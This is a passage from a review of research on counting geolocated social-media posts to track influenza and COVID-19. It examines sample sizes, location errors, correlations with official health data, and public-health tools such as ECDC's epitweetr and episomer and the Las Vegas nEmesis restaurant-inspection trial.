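The first table implies that daily counts should be much noisier than weekly ones. In *A Case Study of the New York City 2012-2013 Influenza Season* (2014), Nagar, Yuan and colleagues tested daily counts in the city where their own survey found geotagged tweets to be most common. They collected 2,972 tweets with flu keywords between 15 October 2012 and 10 May 2013, about 14 a day, and read them all. They located each tweet by its coordinates, or by coordinates from the author's profile if the tweet had none, and rejected profiles that gave a location only in words.

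To get enough tweets, the study collected them from a rectangle of roughly 75 by 195 km that reached into New Jersey and Long Island. The official figures covered emergency visits for flu-like illness in New York City alone. Some of the tweets therefore came from people whose illness would probably never appear in those figures, which has the same effect as placing those people in the wrong city.

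About 63% of the tweets reported an infection. These averaged nine a day, which implies a random error of about 33% in the daily count. The daily count of infection tweets had a correlation of 0.763 with emergency visits, compared with 0.549 for awareness tweets. Broniatowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 for the same city and season using weekly counts. Weekly totals average out much of the daily noise, but the two teams also located and filtered tweets differently, which may explain part of the gap.

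Nagar and colleagues also used infection tweets to estimate emergency visits, and report an average error of 8.4%, compared with 11.8% using Google searches. However, the tweet figure covers four weeks in January, while the Google figure covers seven weeks. Over the same seven weeks, the average error using tweets was 10.3%, so their advantage was smaller than it appeared.

Dividing the city into smaller areas left very little data for each. Nagar and colleagues mapped possible outbreaks using 1,484 tweets from within New York City, or about ten per borough per week if divided equally. They found a cluster in northern Brooklyn, around the Barclays Center arena and the Atlantic Avenue rail terminal, where readers judged a higher share of tweets to come from someone who was definitely ill. But people pass through both places, so a geotag there is weak evidence of where the person lived or caught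 the illness. The researchers had no health data detailed enough to check the cluster.

*Coughing, sneezing, and aching online* (Hartley, Giannini and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt by a children's hospital in Cincinnati to predict its own patient numbers. The researchers collected tweets with exact coordinates from within 55 miles of the city between November 2014 and May 2015. They rejected programs that infer location, such as Carmen, because errors of 50 miles would have been too large. Requiring exact coordinates left 2,737 tweets with symptom words, of which a classifier kept 2,057, or about 11 a day. More than half mentioned "headache", and only about two a day mentioned "flu".

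After prewhitening both series, which removes the seasonal rise and fall, the researchers found correlations of 0.19 to 0.30 between tweets and later visits for respiratory illness. Tweets mentioning "flu" led visits by 11 days, those mentioning "coughing" by 4 and those mentioning "headache" by 2. These correlations aren't comparable with the figures from Columbus or San Diego, which still include the seasonal pattern. Two tweets a day is a weak basis for an 11-day warning, especially as the researchers tested many possible leads and had data from only one season.

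The clearest example of too few posts comes from suburban Cook County, outside Chicago, where the health department ran a trial in the 2016–17 flu season. *Correlation of Tweets Mentioning Influenza Illness and Traditional Surveillance Data* (Heth, Bemis and Christiansen, 2018) describes a program that searched Twitter's live stream for "flu" or "influenza". The program kept tweets sent from inside a boundary drawn around the area, or by users whose profile named one of its towns. Staff then read each tweet to check that the author had recently been ill and appeared to live there.

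Only 113 tweets passed, an average of four a week over the 28 weeks with data. Technical problems left another five weeks without data. The weekly count correlated at 0.46 with the share of laboratory specimens that tested positive and at 0.52 with the share of emergency visits for flu-like illness.

Unlike in Columbus, poor health data probably isn't the explanation, because the two official series had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. In the first table, having only four posts a week would limit the correlation to about 0.71 even if every post followed illness perfectly, so a result near 0.5 is not surprising. Volkova and colleagues also found that forecasts were generally worse for military sites with few tweets.

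Heth and colleagues also note that tweets peaked a week before the official figures did. Shifting the tweets by one week raised the correlations to 0.54 and 0.61. But there were so few tweets that one or two extra by chance could have moved the peak by a week, and the researchers chose the shift after seeing the data.

The department may have had so few tweets partly because of how it collected them. Allen and colleagues avoided the live stream because it gave access to only about 1% of tweets, and instead searched repeatedly for each city.

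### US counties during the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 produced far more posts than seasonal flu, but most US counties still had few posts with a location. *Partisan and Geographic Variation in Emotional Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination* covers 18 million geotagged posts from 3,062 counties over 213 days. Counties averaged 28.6 posts a day, but the median was only 2.1 because large cities produced most of the posts. The median was 642 posts a day for big-city counties and 1.1 for those labelled "aging farmlands".

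Stassinos, Anderson and Züfle (2025), in *Towards using Tweet sentiment for infectious disease detection*, began with many more tweets because they also used profile locations. They drew on about two billion tweets with COVID-19 keywords from February 2020 to March 2021. The table shows how many US tweets were left after each step.

| Step | Tweets left |
|---|---|
| Tweets assigned to the United States | 384.1 million |
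| Remove retweets | 120.7 million |
| Remove tweets that were no longer available | 93.4 million |
| Remove tweets located only from their text | 56.8 million |
| Keep accounts that appeared to belong to individuals | 30.3 million |

The researchers dropped locations taken from tweet text because they were far less accurate than those taken from profiles. The profile locations had an F1 score of at least 0.76 for counties, so some of the remaining tweets were probably still assigned to the wrong county.

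They then required at least 30 tweets per county over seven days. The random error in an average of 30 tweets is about 18% of the spread among individual tweets, so this minimum is lenient. Even so, only 1,442 of the 3,025 counties with any tweets had enough data on at least 200 days to appear on the map of county results.

Stassinos and colleagues measured the sentiment of tweets (how positive or negative the wording was) rather than how many people tweeted. They expected sentiment to become more negative as cases rose. Across all counties and weeks, the correlation between sentiment and cases was between −0.063 and 0.017, depending on which of four programs scored the tweets. The correlations were statistically significant because there were so many observations, but even the strongest accounts for less than half a percent of the variation.

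For individual counties, the correlation ranged from −0.76 to 0.51. It was more often negative in the Northeast and positive in parts of the West and Midwest. When counties were compared with one another at the same time, the correlation was positive in the spring of 2020, negative that summer (about −0.15), and positive again in November.

Random error and wrong locations can't easily explain these reversals. Both would pull the correlations towards zero, and chance could change the sign in a single county, but not across a whole region for months. More likely, the link between mood and cases changed. Stassinos and colleagues suggest that the correlation was positive in spring partly because many counties had no cases yet, but people there were already writing negatively about COVID-19.

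The researchers argue that sentiment could have served as an early warning in the places and periods where it correlated strongly with cases. But they compared sentiment with cases in the same week, so they did not test whether sentiment changed before cases did. Health officials would also have had to know in advance whether rising cases would make local tweets more negative or more positive. These results are little help in judging counts of infection posts, which measure something other than sentiment.

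*Geosocial Media's Early Warning Capabilities Across US County-Level Political Clusters* tested the number of posts, but not for individual counties. It began with 727 million geotagged posts and kept the 242 million whose location lay entirely within one county. *How politics affect pandemic forecasting*, which describes a collection of the same size, kept about 420 million because it needed only a location within one state. Requiring a county instead of a state appears to have excluded about 40% of the posts that could be placed in a state.

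*The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) includes tweets that have only a place tag by putting each one at the centre of the tagged area. This keeps more data than discarding them would, but it introduces location errors, which are larger in thinly populated regions and for tags that cover a large area.

After keyword filtering, the study of political clusters had 3.3 million relevant posts over 26 months, an average of only about ten per county per week. The researchers pooled the counties into three groups by how they voted, each with about a third of the US population. In Democratic counties, the highest correlation across the tested time shifts was above 0.9 in five of six COVID-19 waves. No group's posts gave a clear early signal of the third wave, in the winter of 2020–21. The main event visible in the posts then was President Trump's infection in October.

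Pooling solves the problem of small counts, but a county health officer can't use an estimate for a third of the country. The study also shows that bias can change over time. In Democratic counties, relevant posts peaked at 5.7% of all posts in the first wave and at 1.5% in the Omicron wave, when far more people were infected. A line fitted to the first wave would have greatly underestimated infections in the Omicron wave. Researchers can't easily repeat this work on newer outbreaks, because X now requires a commercial agreement for comparable data, which it used to offer through academic access.

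In *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023) tried to warn individual counties of outbreaks. They chose 97 counties, including all with more than a million people. Their system could draw on Google searches, geotagged tweets, searches by doctors, travel data and past case counts. It gave early warning of 254 out of 367 outbreaks. Excluding alarms that were followed by a smaller rise in cases, its positive predictive value was 72% for counties and 85% for states.

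Tweets seem to have contributed little. For each successive outbreak in a county, the researchers listed the ten signals that the system had chosen most often, and the lists contained only search terms and case counts. This is not a direct test of tweets, since dozens of search terms were also candidates for those few places. The tweet count also included keywords such as "face mask" and "panic buying", so it would have picked up many awareness posts.

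### Local illness or a shared season

A strong correlation between a city's post counts and its influenza cases may not show that the posts contain local information, because influenza often rises and falls at about the same time in different cities. If two cities have identical seasons, a program could assign half of each city's posts to the other without changing either correlation. Misplaced posts distort local estimates most when one city has an outbreak and its neighbour does not, which is also when those estimates would be most useful.

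Allen and colleagues compared each city's tweets with national figures as well as local ones, which allows a rough check. In seven of the 11 cities with sentinel figures, the tweets matched the national figures better than the city's own. This could mean that the tweets mostly followed the national season, or that the local figures were poor.

The emergency data support the second explanation. In four of the five cities that had them, tweets matched local emergency visits better than they matched the national figure. The difference was largest in Boston (0.804 for local visits, 0.433 for the national figure), but Boston had only nine weeks of emergency data. San Diego had the next largest difference (0.916 and 0.626) and more weeks of data. The tweets there seem to have captured something specific to the city, although its emergency figures cover fewer weeks than the national ones.

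In four of the six regions with more than one city, the cities' combined tweets correlated better with CDC's regional figures than any single city's tweets did. Portland and Seattle had correlations of 0.837 and 0.807 separately and 0.928 together. Combining cities averages out random error and the effects of local news, and it corrects some location errors, because a post assigned to the wrong city still counts toward the right total if both cities are included. But one city with poor data can lower the combined correlation. Philadelphia and Washington each had correlations above 0.7, but the correlation was only 0.504 when their tweets were combined with Baltimore's.

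*Using Social Media to Perform Local Influenza Surveillance in an Inner-City Hospital* (Broniatowski, Dredze and colleagues, 2015) compared how well Baltimore, Maryland and national tweets fit flu data from one Baltimore hospital. It used infection tweets located by Carmen from November 2011 to March 2014, and measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra complexity and is lower for better models. For laboratory-confirmed flu cases, the AIC was 620 with Baltimore tweets, 624 with Maryland tweets and 627 with national tweets. For visits with flu-like illness, the order was reversed, at 1,013 for Baltimore, 1,012 for Maryland and 1,009 for the whole country.

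City tweets therefore had a small advantage for confirmed influenza and none for flu-like illness. Errors in Carmen's locations could have hidden a larger advantage, but so could the small number of Baltimore tweets or a local season that closely followed the national one. Researchers could separate these causes by deliberately assigning a known share of posts to the wrong city and measuring how much the estimates worsen, but none of these city studies reports such a test.

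## Public-health systems that monitor posts

Health agencies have used post counts to estimate how much illness there is, as in the nowcasts described so far, and to flag sudden rises in posts about a disease, which staff then investigate. A system that only flags rises doesn't need to be fitted to official figures, because it compares posts only with earlier posts. A burst of posts about a newspaper report would distort a nowcast, but it may help an agency find a new outbreak.

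### HealthTweets.org

The website HealthTweets.org estimated levels of illness from tweets for health officials. Dredze, Cheng and colleagues explained in *HealthTweets.org* (2014) that research on Twitter had given promising results, but officials lacked the technology and resources to produce similar figures themselves. Every day the site ran about 10 million tweets through the classifiers from the 2012–13 influenza study and the location program Carmen. Officials could look up the flu rate in a city, compare it with rates elsewhere, or watch the flu spread on an animated map.

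For the first week of 2015, the site counted 3,067 US flu tweets and 443,291 US tweets in its random sample, which gave a rate of 0.69%. The flu tweets came from a separate keyword stream, so the rate was useful only for comparing one week or place with another, not as the share of tweets that reported flu.

The feed's data begin in November 2011, and it stopped updating in 2020, according to CMU Delphi's *Twitter Stream*, which documents an archive of the figures. Twitter had not yet begun charging for the data the site relied on.

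### How epitweetr raised an alert

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) built epitweetr to flag rises in the number of tweets about a topic. It did not estimate case numbers. ECDC tested a prototype in August 2019 on tweets about Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and released the first full version in October 2020. The version that Espinosa and colleagues evaluated followed 70 topics, mostly infectious diseases, in English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. It counted each day's tweets about a topic in each country, excluding retweets and quotes, and compared that count with the counts from the previous seven days.

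The documentation that ECDC wrote for episomer, the tool that later replaced epitweetr, gives the formula:

threshold = m + t × s × √(1 + 1/7)

Here m is the mean of the previous seven daily counts and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. At the default false-alarm rate of 2.5%, t is 2.45, so the threshold is the mean plus 2.62 standard deviations.

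Suppose the daily numbers of tweets about measles in one country over the past week were 12, 15, 9, 14, 11, 13 and 10. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the threshold is 12 + 2.62 × 2.16 = 17.7. It would take at least 18 tweets today to raise an alert.

At a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, a tool monitoring 200 countries would produce about five false alerts a day for every topic. Episomer therefore divides the rate by the number of countries unless the user turns this off. In the example, that would raise the threshold from 17.7 to 29.8, so tweets about measles could double without causing an alert.

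A recent spike can also hide a new one. If the last of the seven counts had been 40 instead of 10, the original threshold would have been 44, and a second day with 40 tweets would have gone unnoticed. Both tools reduce this problem by giving unusual days less weight.

The rule works best for sudden rises and can miss gradual ones. If the count goes up by the same number every day, the threshold stays above the count, however steep the rise. After a week with 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 tweets, the threshold is 18.7, so 17 tweets today raise no alert. If the rise continues, the count and the threshold will both be one higher tomorrow. A nowcast would show this rise clearly.

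### Six weeks of epitweetr alerts

Espinosa and colleagues tested epitweetr on working days from 19 October to 30 November 2020, during which it sent 11,313 alerts. Staff looked at each alert's topic, place, number of tweets and most common words, and judged 448 alerts worth assessing. They then searched for the tweets behind those alerts and checked the information against official sources, which confirmed 334 of them.

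The positive predictive value was therefore 3.0% for all alerts and 74.6% for those that staff assessed. Staff had already dismissed the other 96% of alerts, so only the 3.0% measures how epitweetr performs alone. That figure may be slightly too low, because staff did not investigate the dismissed alerts and may have missed some real events.

Over the test's 31 working days, staff received about 365 alerts a day, assessed 14 or 15 of them and confirmed about 11. If a quick look at each alert takes ten seconds and each assessment takes ten minutes, the work takes almost three and a half hours a day. ECDC has a duty officer at all hours and a team for this kind of screening. A city health department with one epidemiologist would find the workload much harder to manage.

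Of the 448 alerts that staff assessed, 49 involved a single tweet, and only 24 of those led to a confirmed event. When nobody has tweeted about a disease in a country for a week, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so one tweet passes the threshold.

ECDC staff also monitored Twitter by hand during the test, and the table compares the two methods. A signal is a possible threat that staff judged worth assessing. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

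| Measure | Epitweetr | Manual monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 448 | 273 |
| Confirmed signals | 334 | 269 |
| Positive predictive value | 74.6% | about 98% |
| Share of all 570 signals | 78.6% | 47.9% |
| Share of all 454 confirmed signals | 73.6% | 59.3% |

Espinosa and colleagues report a sensitivity of 78.6% for epitweetr and 47.9% for the other method. These figures are the percentage of the 570 signals found by either method that each one detected, including signals that proved false. Sensitivity normally means the share of all real events that a method detects, but there was no complete list of events to check against. When only confirmed signals count, epitweetr's lead falls from about 31 percentage points to 14. An outbreak that both methods missed would not affect any of these figures.

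Epitweetr's advantage came entirely from diseases other than COVID-19. Of 157 confirmed COVID-19 signals, manual monitoring found 133 and epitweetr no more than 63. The researchers think their keywords were too general for such a widely discussed subject. A few dozen tweets about a new local outbreak make little difference to a count already in the thousands.

Epitweetr and people reading Twitter found 16 events in common, ten of them related to COVID-19. Staff confirmed these a median of 48.6 hours sooner with epitweetr (interquartile range 23.7 to 102.8 hours). This doesn't show that epitweetr was ahead of health authorities, because an event counted only if an official source had confirmed or announced it.

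Those 16 events accounted for 149 confirmed signals, because one event could produce alerts on several days and for several places. A single hantavirus case, for example, could appear under Argentina, South America and the Americas. The 334 confirmed alerts therefore probably represent far fewer outbreaks. Staff also had to work out where each event was happening, since epitweetr found the right country for only 30.1% of tweets in a separate check.

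The study is useful evidence about workload, but the tool's developers ran the test. It covers six weeks in the middle of a pandemic, when both Twitter and the agency were unusually busy with one disease. But ECDC found epitweetr useful enough to add to its routine screening in October 2020. By the time the study came out in 2022, Italy's National Institute of Health and the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean office were also using or testing it. Espinosa and colleagues advise agencies to combine it with other sources and say it would have limited benefit alone.

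### Choosing restaurants to inspect in Las Vegas

The Southern Nevada Health District, which covers Las Vegas, used tweets for a more specific purpose. It wanted to know which restaurants to inspect first. Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues (2016), in *Deploying nEmesis*, describe a program that looked for people who became ill after eating out:

- It collected tweets with exact coordinates from the Las Vegas area and matched each one to any food venue within 50 metres.
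- It followed the authors of the matched tweets for five days and collected everything they posted, with or without a location. This mattered because many diners were tourists who might fall ill after going home.
- A classifier scored each later tweet by adding up weights for its words and phrases. "Stomach" added 1.76 and "sick of being" subtracted 0.60, and a total above 1.0 counted as a report of illness.
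- The program ranked venues by the number of customers who later seemed to be ill.

On a typical day, the program collected about 15,900 geotagged tweets. About 1,000 of these, posted by 600 people, matched a food venue. The program found an average of 12 new tweets a day that strongly suggested food poisoning. If the person who posted one had visited several restaurants, the tweet counted against all of them, and the health district relied on reports from other customers to identify the one responsible.

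In a test on 10,000 tweets, the classifier found 96% of the real reports of illness, and 75% of the tweets it accepted were real reports. Its precision in daily use was probably lower, because the test set probably had a much higher share of real reports than the live stream. Sadilek and colleagues estimate one such report for every 2,500 other tweets, so 10,000 random tweets would contain only about four.

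The trial ran from 2 January to 31 March 2015 and had a stronger design than the comparisons of past data described earlier. For each restaurant that the program flagged from tweets, the health district chose a similar one nearby with the same type of permit. The same inspector visited both without knowing which one had been flagged. The paper reports 142 inspections, while a presentation by the Southern Nevada Health District (2016) gives 72 in each group, or 144.

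Inspectors gave flagged restaurants an average of 9 demerits and the others 6, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). A C, the first grade that indicates a serious health hazard, starts at 21 demerits, although a repeated violation can also lower a restaurant's grade. Eleven flagged restaurants received a C or worse, compared with seven of the others.

Sadilek and colleagues call this a 64% improvement, but 11 restaurants is 57% more than 7. The 64% appears to be 7 divided by 11. A difference of four could also be due to chance. The result for demerits is stronger because it uses every inspection.

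The paper also estimates, on much weaker evidence, that choosing every inspection this way would prevent more than 9,000 illnesses a year in Las Vegas. The calculation treats each of the four additional poor grades as a prevented outbreak that would have made an average of 17.8 people ill, then scales the result to a full year of inspections. Many restaurants with a C never cause an outbreak, and the trial did not measure how many diners fell ill.

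The health district also investigated fewer reports of food poisoning during the trial. It investigated five, compared with 11 in the same months of 2014 and an average of 7.3 over seven years, but said it could not determine whether the drop was statistically significant. Through the program, inspectors found a seafood business without a permit, which was missing from the district's records, and an employee who was handling food while ill.

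The program could not have worked with location tags as broad as "Las Vegas", because it had to identify the building someone was in. The phone locations it used were accurate to between 9 and 50 metres, and in a casino or shopping centre even that could cover several restaurants. Sadilek and colleagues write that tweets from smartphones usually carry precise coordinates, but the studies described earlier found geotags on only about 2% of tweets. Most diners therefore posted nothing that the program could use, and the matched inspections helped the district cover places where few people tweeted.

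The timing was also fortunate, because Twitter made the first of its two cuts to exact coordinates in April 2015, the month after the trial ended. The health district had won a CDC grant to develop the program further and planned a full launch, but each cut would have left a program built this way with far fewer tweets.

### When Twitter began charging for data

On 2 February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data interface a week later. The announcement, which hawksey.info (2023) reproduced, promised a paid basic service but gave no price. According to Indicator, the free service that followed let outside programs post tweets but not collect them.

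*Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (Salathé and Mohanty, 2025) puts the reported price of enterprise access to Twitter data at about $42,000 a month. The cheapest paid plan provided only a tiny fraction of the data that had been free. The paper cites a survey in which 60% of Twitter-based research projects had stalled, moved to another platform or been cancelled. The source for that figure dates from April 2023, so it describes the early disruption and doesn't show how many projects later recovered.

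Epitweetr collected its last tweet on 19 April 2023, according to the *Supervisory Opinion on the Use of Social Media Monitoring for Epidemic Intelligence* (2023) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data. ECDC deleted the original tweets and kept only anonymous totals. Staff continued to check about 100 Twitter accounts and 40 Facebook accounts by hand once or twice a day. Most of these accounts belonged to health agencies, universities, journalists and known experts.

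Restarting epitweetr faced legal obstacles as well as financial ones. EDPS concluded that existing EU law did not give ECDC a clear enough basis for collecting posts that might reveal people's health. It also found that ECDC had not shown that automated monitoring was essential for detecting outbreaks rather than merely convenient. Until the law changed, ECDC would need to publish detailed rules on what data it collected, why, and how long it kept them.

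Privacy rules also affect accuracy, because a system that collects less personal information has fewer clues to where its posts come from. Epitweetr, for example, used the text of each tweet to find a location, and it also stored the location in the author's profile.

### Episomer, the replacement that reads Bluesky

ECDC went about three years without a public successor to epitweetr. It launched episomer in 2026, as The Brussels Times' *New EU disease-tracking tool scans social media to identify outbreaks* (2026) reported. The new tool has much the same design, but it collects posts from Bluesky, which provides them for free. ECDC says users can extend it to other platforms, but in November, ESCAIDE's *Episomer* (2026), a workshop announcement for a European conference on infectious diseases, still listed only Bluesky as available.

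The supply of posts is now a bigger concern than access to them. Episomer can request up to 300,000 posts every five minutes, while epitweetr could request between 18,000 and 45,000 tweets every 15 minutes. But Espinosa (2026), in *Internal Procedure on Automated Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence*, expects episomer to collect only about 150,000 posts a month, which it could request in less than three minutes.

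That is about 5,000 posts a day across all diseases and countries. If episomer follows 70 topics, as epitweetr did in 2020, each topic averages about 70 posts a day worldwide. Popular topics will have many more, so the normal daily count for most diseases in most countries must be close to zero. A single post could then trigger an alert, and about half of the one-tweet alerts from epitweetr that were assessed were false. Users can choose not to receive alerts based on one post.

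Episomer determines a post's location only from its text. It matches place names much as epitweetr did, and if a post contains several, it gives priority to the one closest to the disease keyword. A post that names no place, such as "I have measles" written by someone in Lisbon, counts toward the world total but not Portugal's.

This makes sense for a tool that looks for news of outbreaks, but it means the country counts can't be used to estimate illness. People rarely name their own country when they say they are ill, so the counts would miss most of these posts. ECDC counts posts only by country, and even a perfect program could not identify a city that the author never mentioned.

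By default, an alert should arrive within three and a half hours of the posts that triggered it. Staff then check the information with official sources or ECDC's own contacts. According to Espinosa, no episomer data goes directly into anything ECDC publishes. A false alert therefore takes up staff time but should not lead to a false public warning. ECDC keeps the original posts for about three months and the totals for about six, and it deletes or anonymises a user's posts on request. These rules cover several of the points EDPS had raised.

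No evaluation of episomer appears to have been published. The peer-reviewed publication that ECDC's documentation cites for the method is the 2022 study of epitweetr, whose figures may not apply to a different platform with fewer posts. ECDC has also changed the software since the 2020 test. Staff can now correct its locations and label its alerts, and episomer learns from both, which could reduce the number of useless alerts.

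ECDC could fairly easily test whether posts give any warning before health authorities do, which the 2020 study left open. It could repeat that study's comparison with manual monitoring and also record when each event first appeared in an official report.

### Ninety million Mastodon posts

Mastodon is another possible source of posts. It consists of thousands of separately run servers that exchange messages, so no single company can cut off access to all of them. Salathé and Mohanty collected more than 90 million public Mastodon posts from September 2023 to October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to identify posts about health and to separate personal experiences from discussion of health policy.

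A study of Mastodon posts found that a measurable share concerned health and that this share changed over time. It concluded that Mastodon produces enough posts for continuous monitoring. The study did not compare its results with case data, and notes that this still needs to be done. A "personal health experience" could also be a broken arm or a chronic illness, so the count is much broader than a count of posts about infections. The analysis combines posts from everywhere and gives no results for individual countries.

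Salathé and Mohanty give other reasons besides this pilot for using small platforms. They point out that a source can be useful without representing the whole population, as long as its posts rise and fall with illness. They also note that the early Twitter studies were done when Twitter was not much larger than some of today's newer platforms, and that a single language model can now sort posts in many languages. They recommend concentrating on common illnesses such as influenza and COVID-19, which even a small group of users will catch in noticeable numbers.

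The numbers give this argument some support at the national level. The Mastodon collection averaged about 1.5 million posts a week, roughly a tenth of the number Culotta collected in 2009–10. If people mentioned flu as often as they did then, about 1,000 posts a week would contain the word "flu". Gesualdo and colleagues needed only about 230 tweets a week to match US figures, but they relied on most English tweets coming from the United States, which may not be true of Mastodon posts.

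Estimates become less reliable for smaller places because there are fewer flu posts to count. A country that wrote 5% of the posts would have about 50 flu posts a week, with a random error of about 14%, and a city that wrote 0.1% would have about one. These counts are probably too high, because Culotta's data came from the swine flu pandemic.

Low reach also makes it harder to keep the relationship between post counts and illness stable. Salathé and Mohanty cite a Reuters Institute report that Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon each reach at most 2% of people worldwide for news. They also describe users leaving Twitter (now X) partly along political lines, with Mastodon and Bluesky attracting left-leaning people. Each new wave of users from X could change the mix of people on these platforms, and a few hundred thousand newcomers change a small platform far more than a large one.

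Open access also has limits, because some Mastodon servers forbid data collection without consent. Researchers who respect these rules will miss those servers' users. If a large server adopted such a rule in the middle of winter, the post count could fall without any change in illness.

Salathé and Mohanty suggest combining several platforms with search data, online forums and surveys of volunteers. They hope the EU's Digital Services Act, which includes rules on researchers' access to data from large platforms, will make this easier. Combining platforms would increase the number of posts and reduce dependence on any one company. But X, Weibo, Bluesky and Mastodon provide different information about where their users are, so researchers would have to measure location errors separately for each platform before adding the counts.
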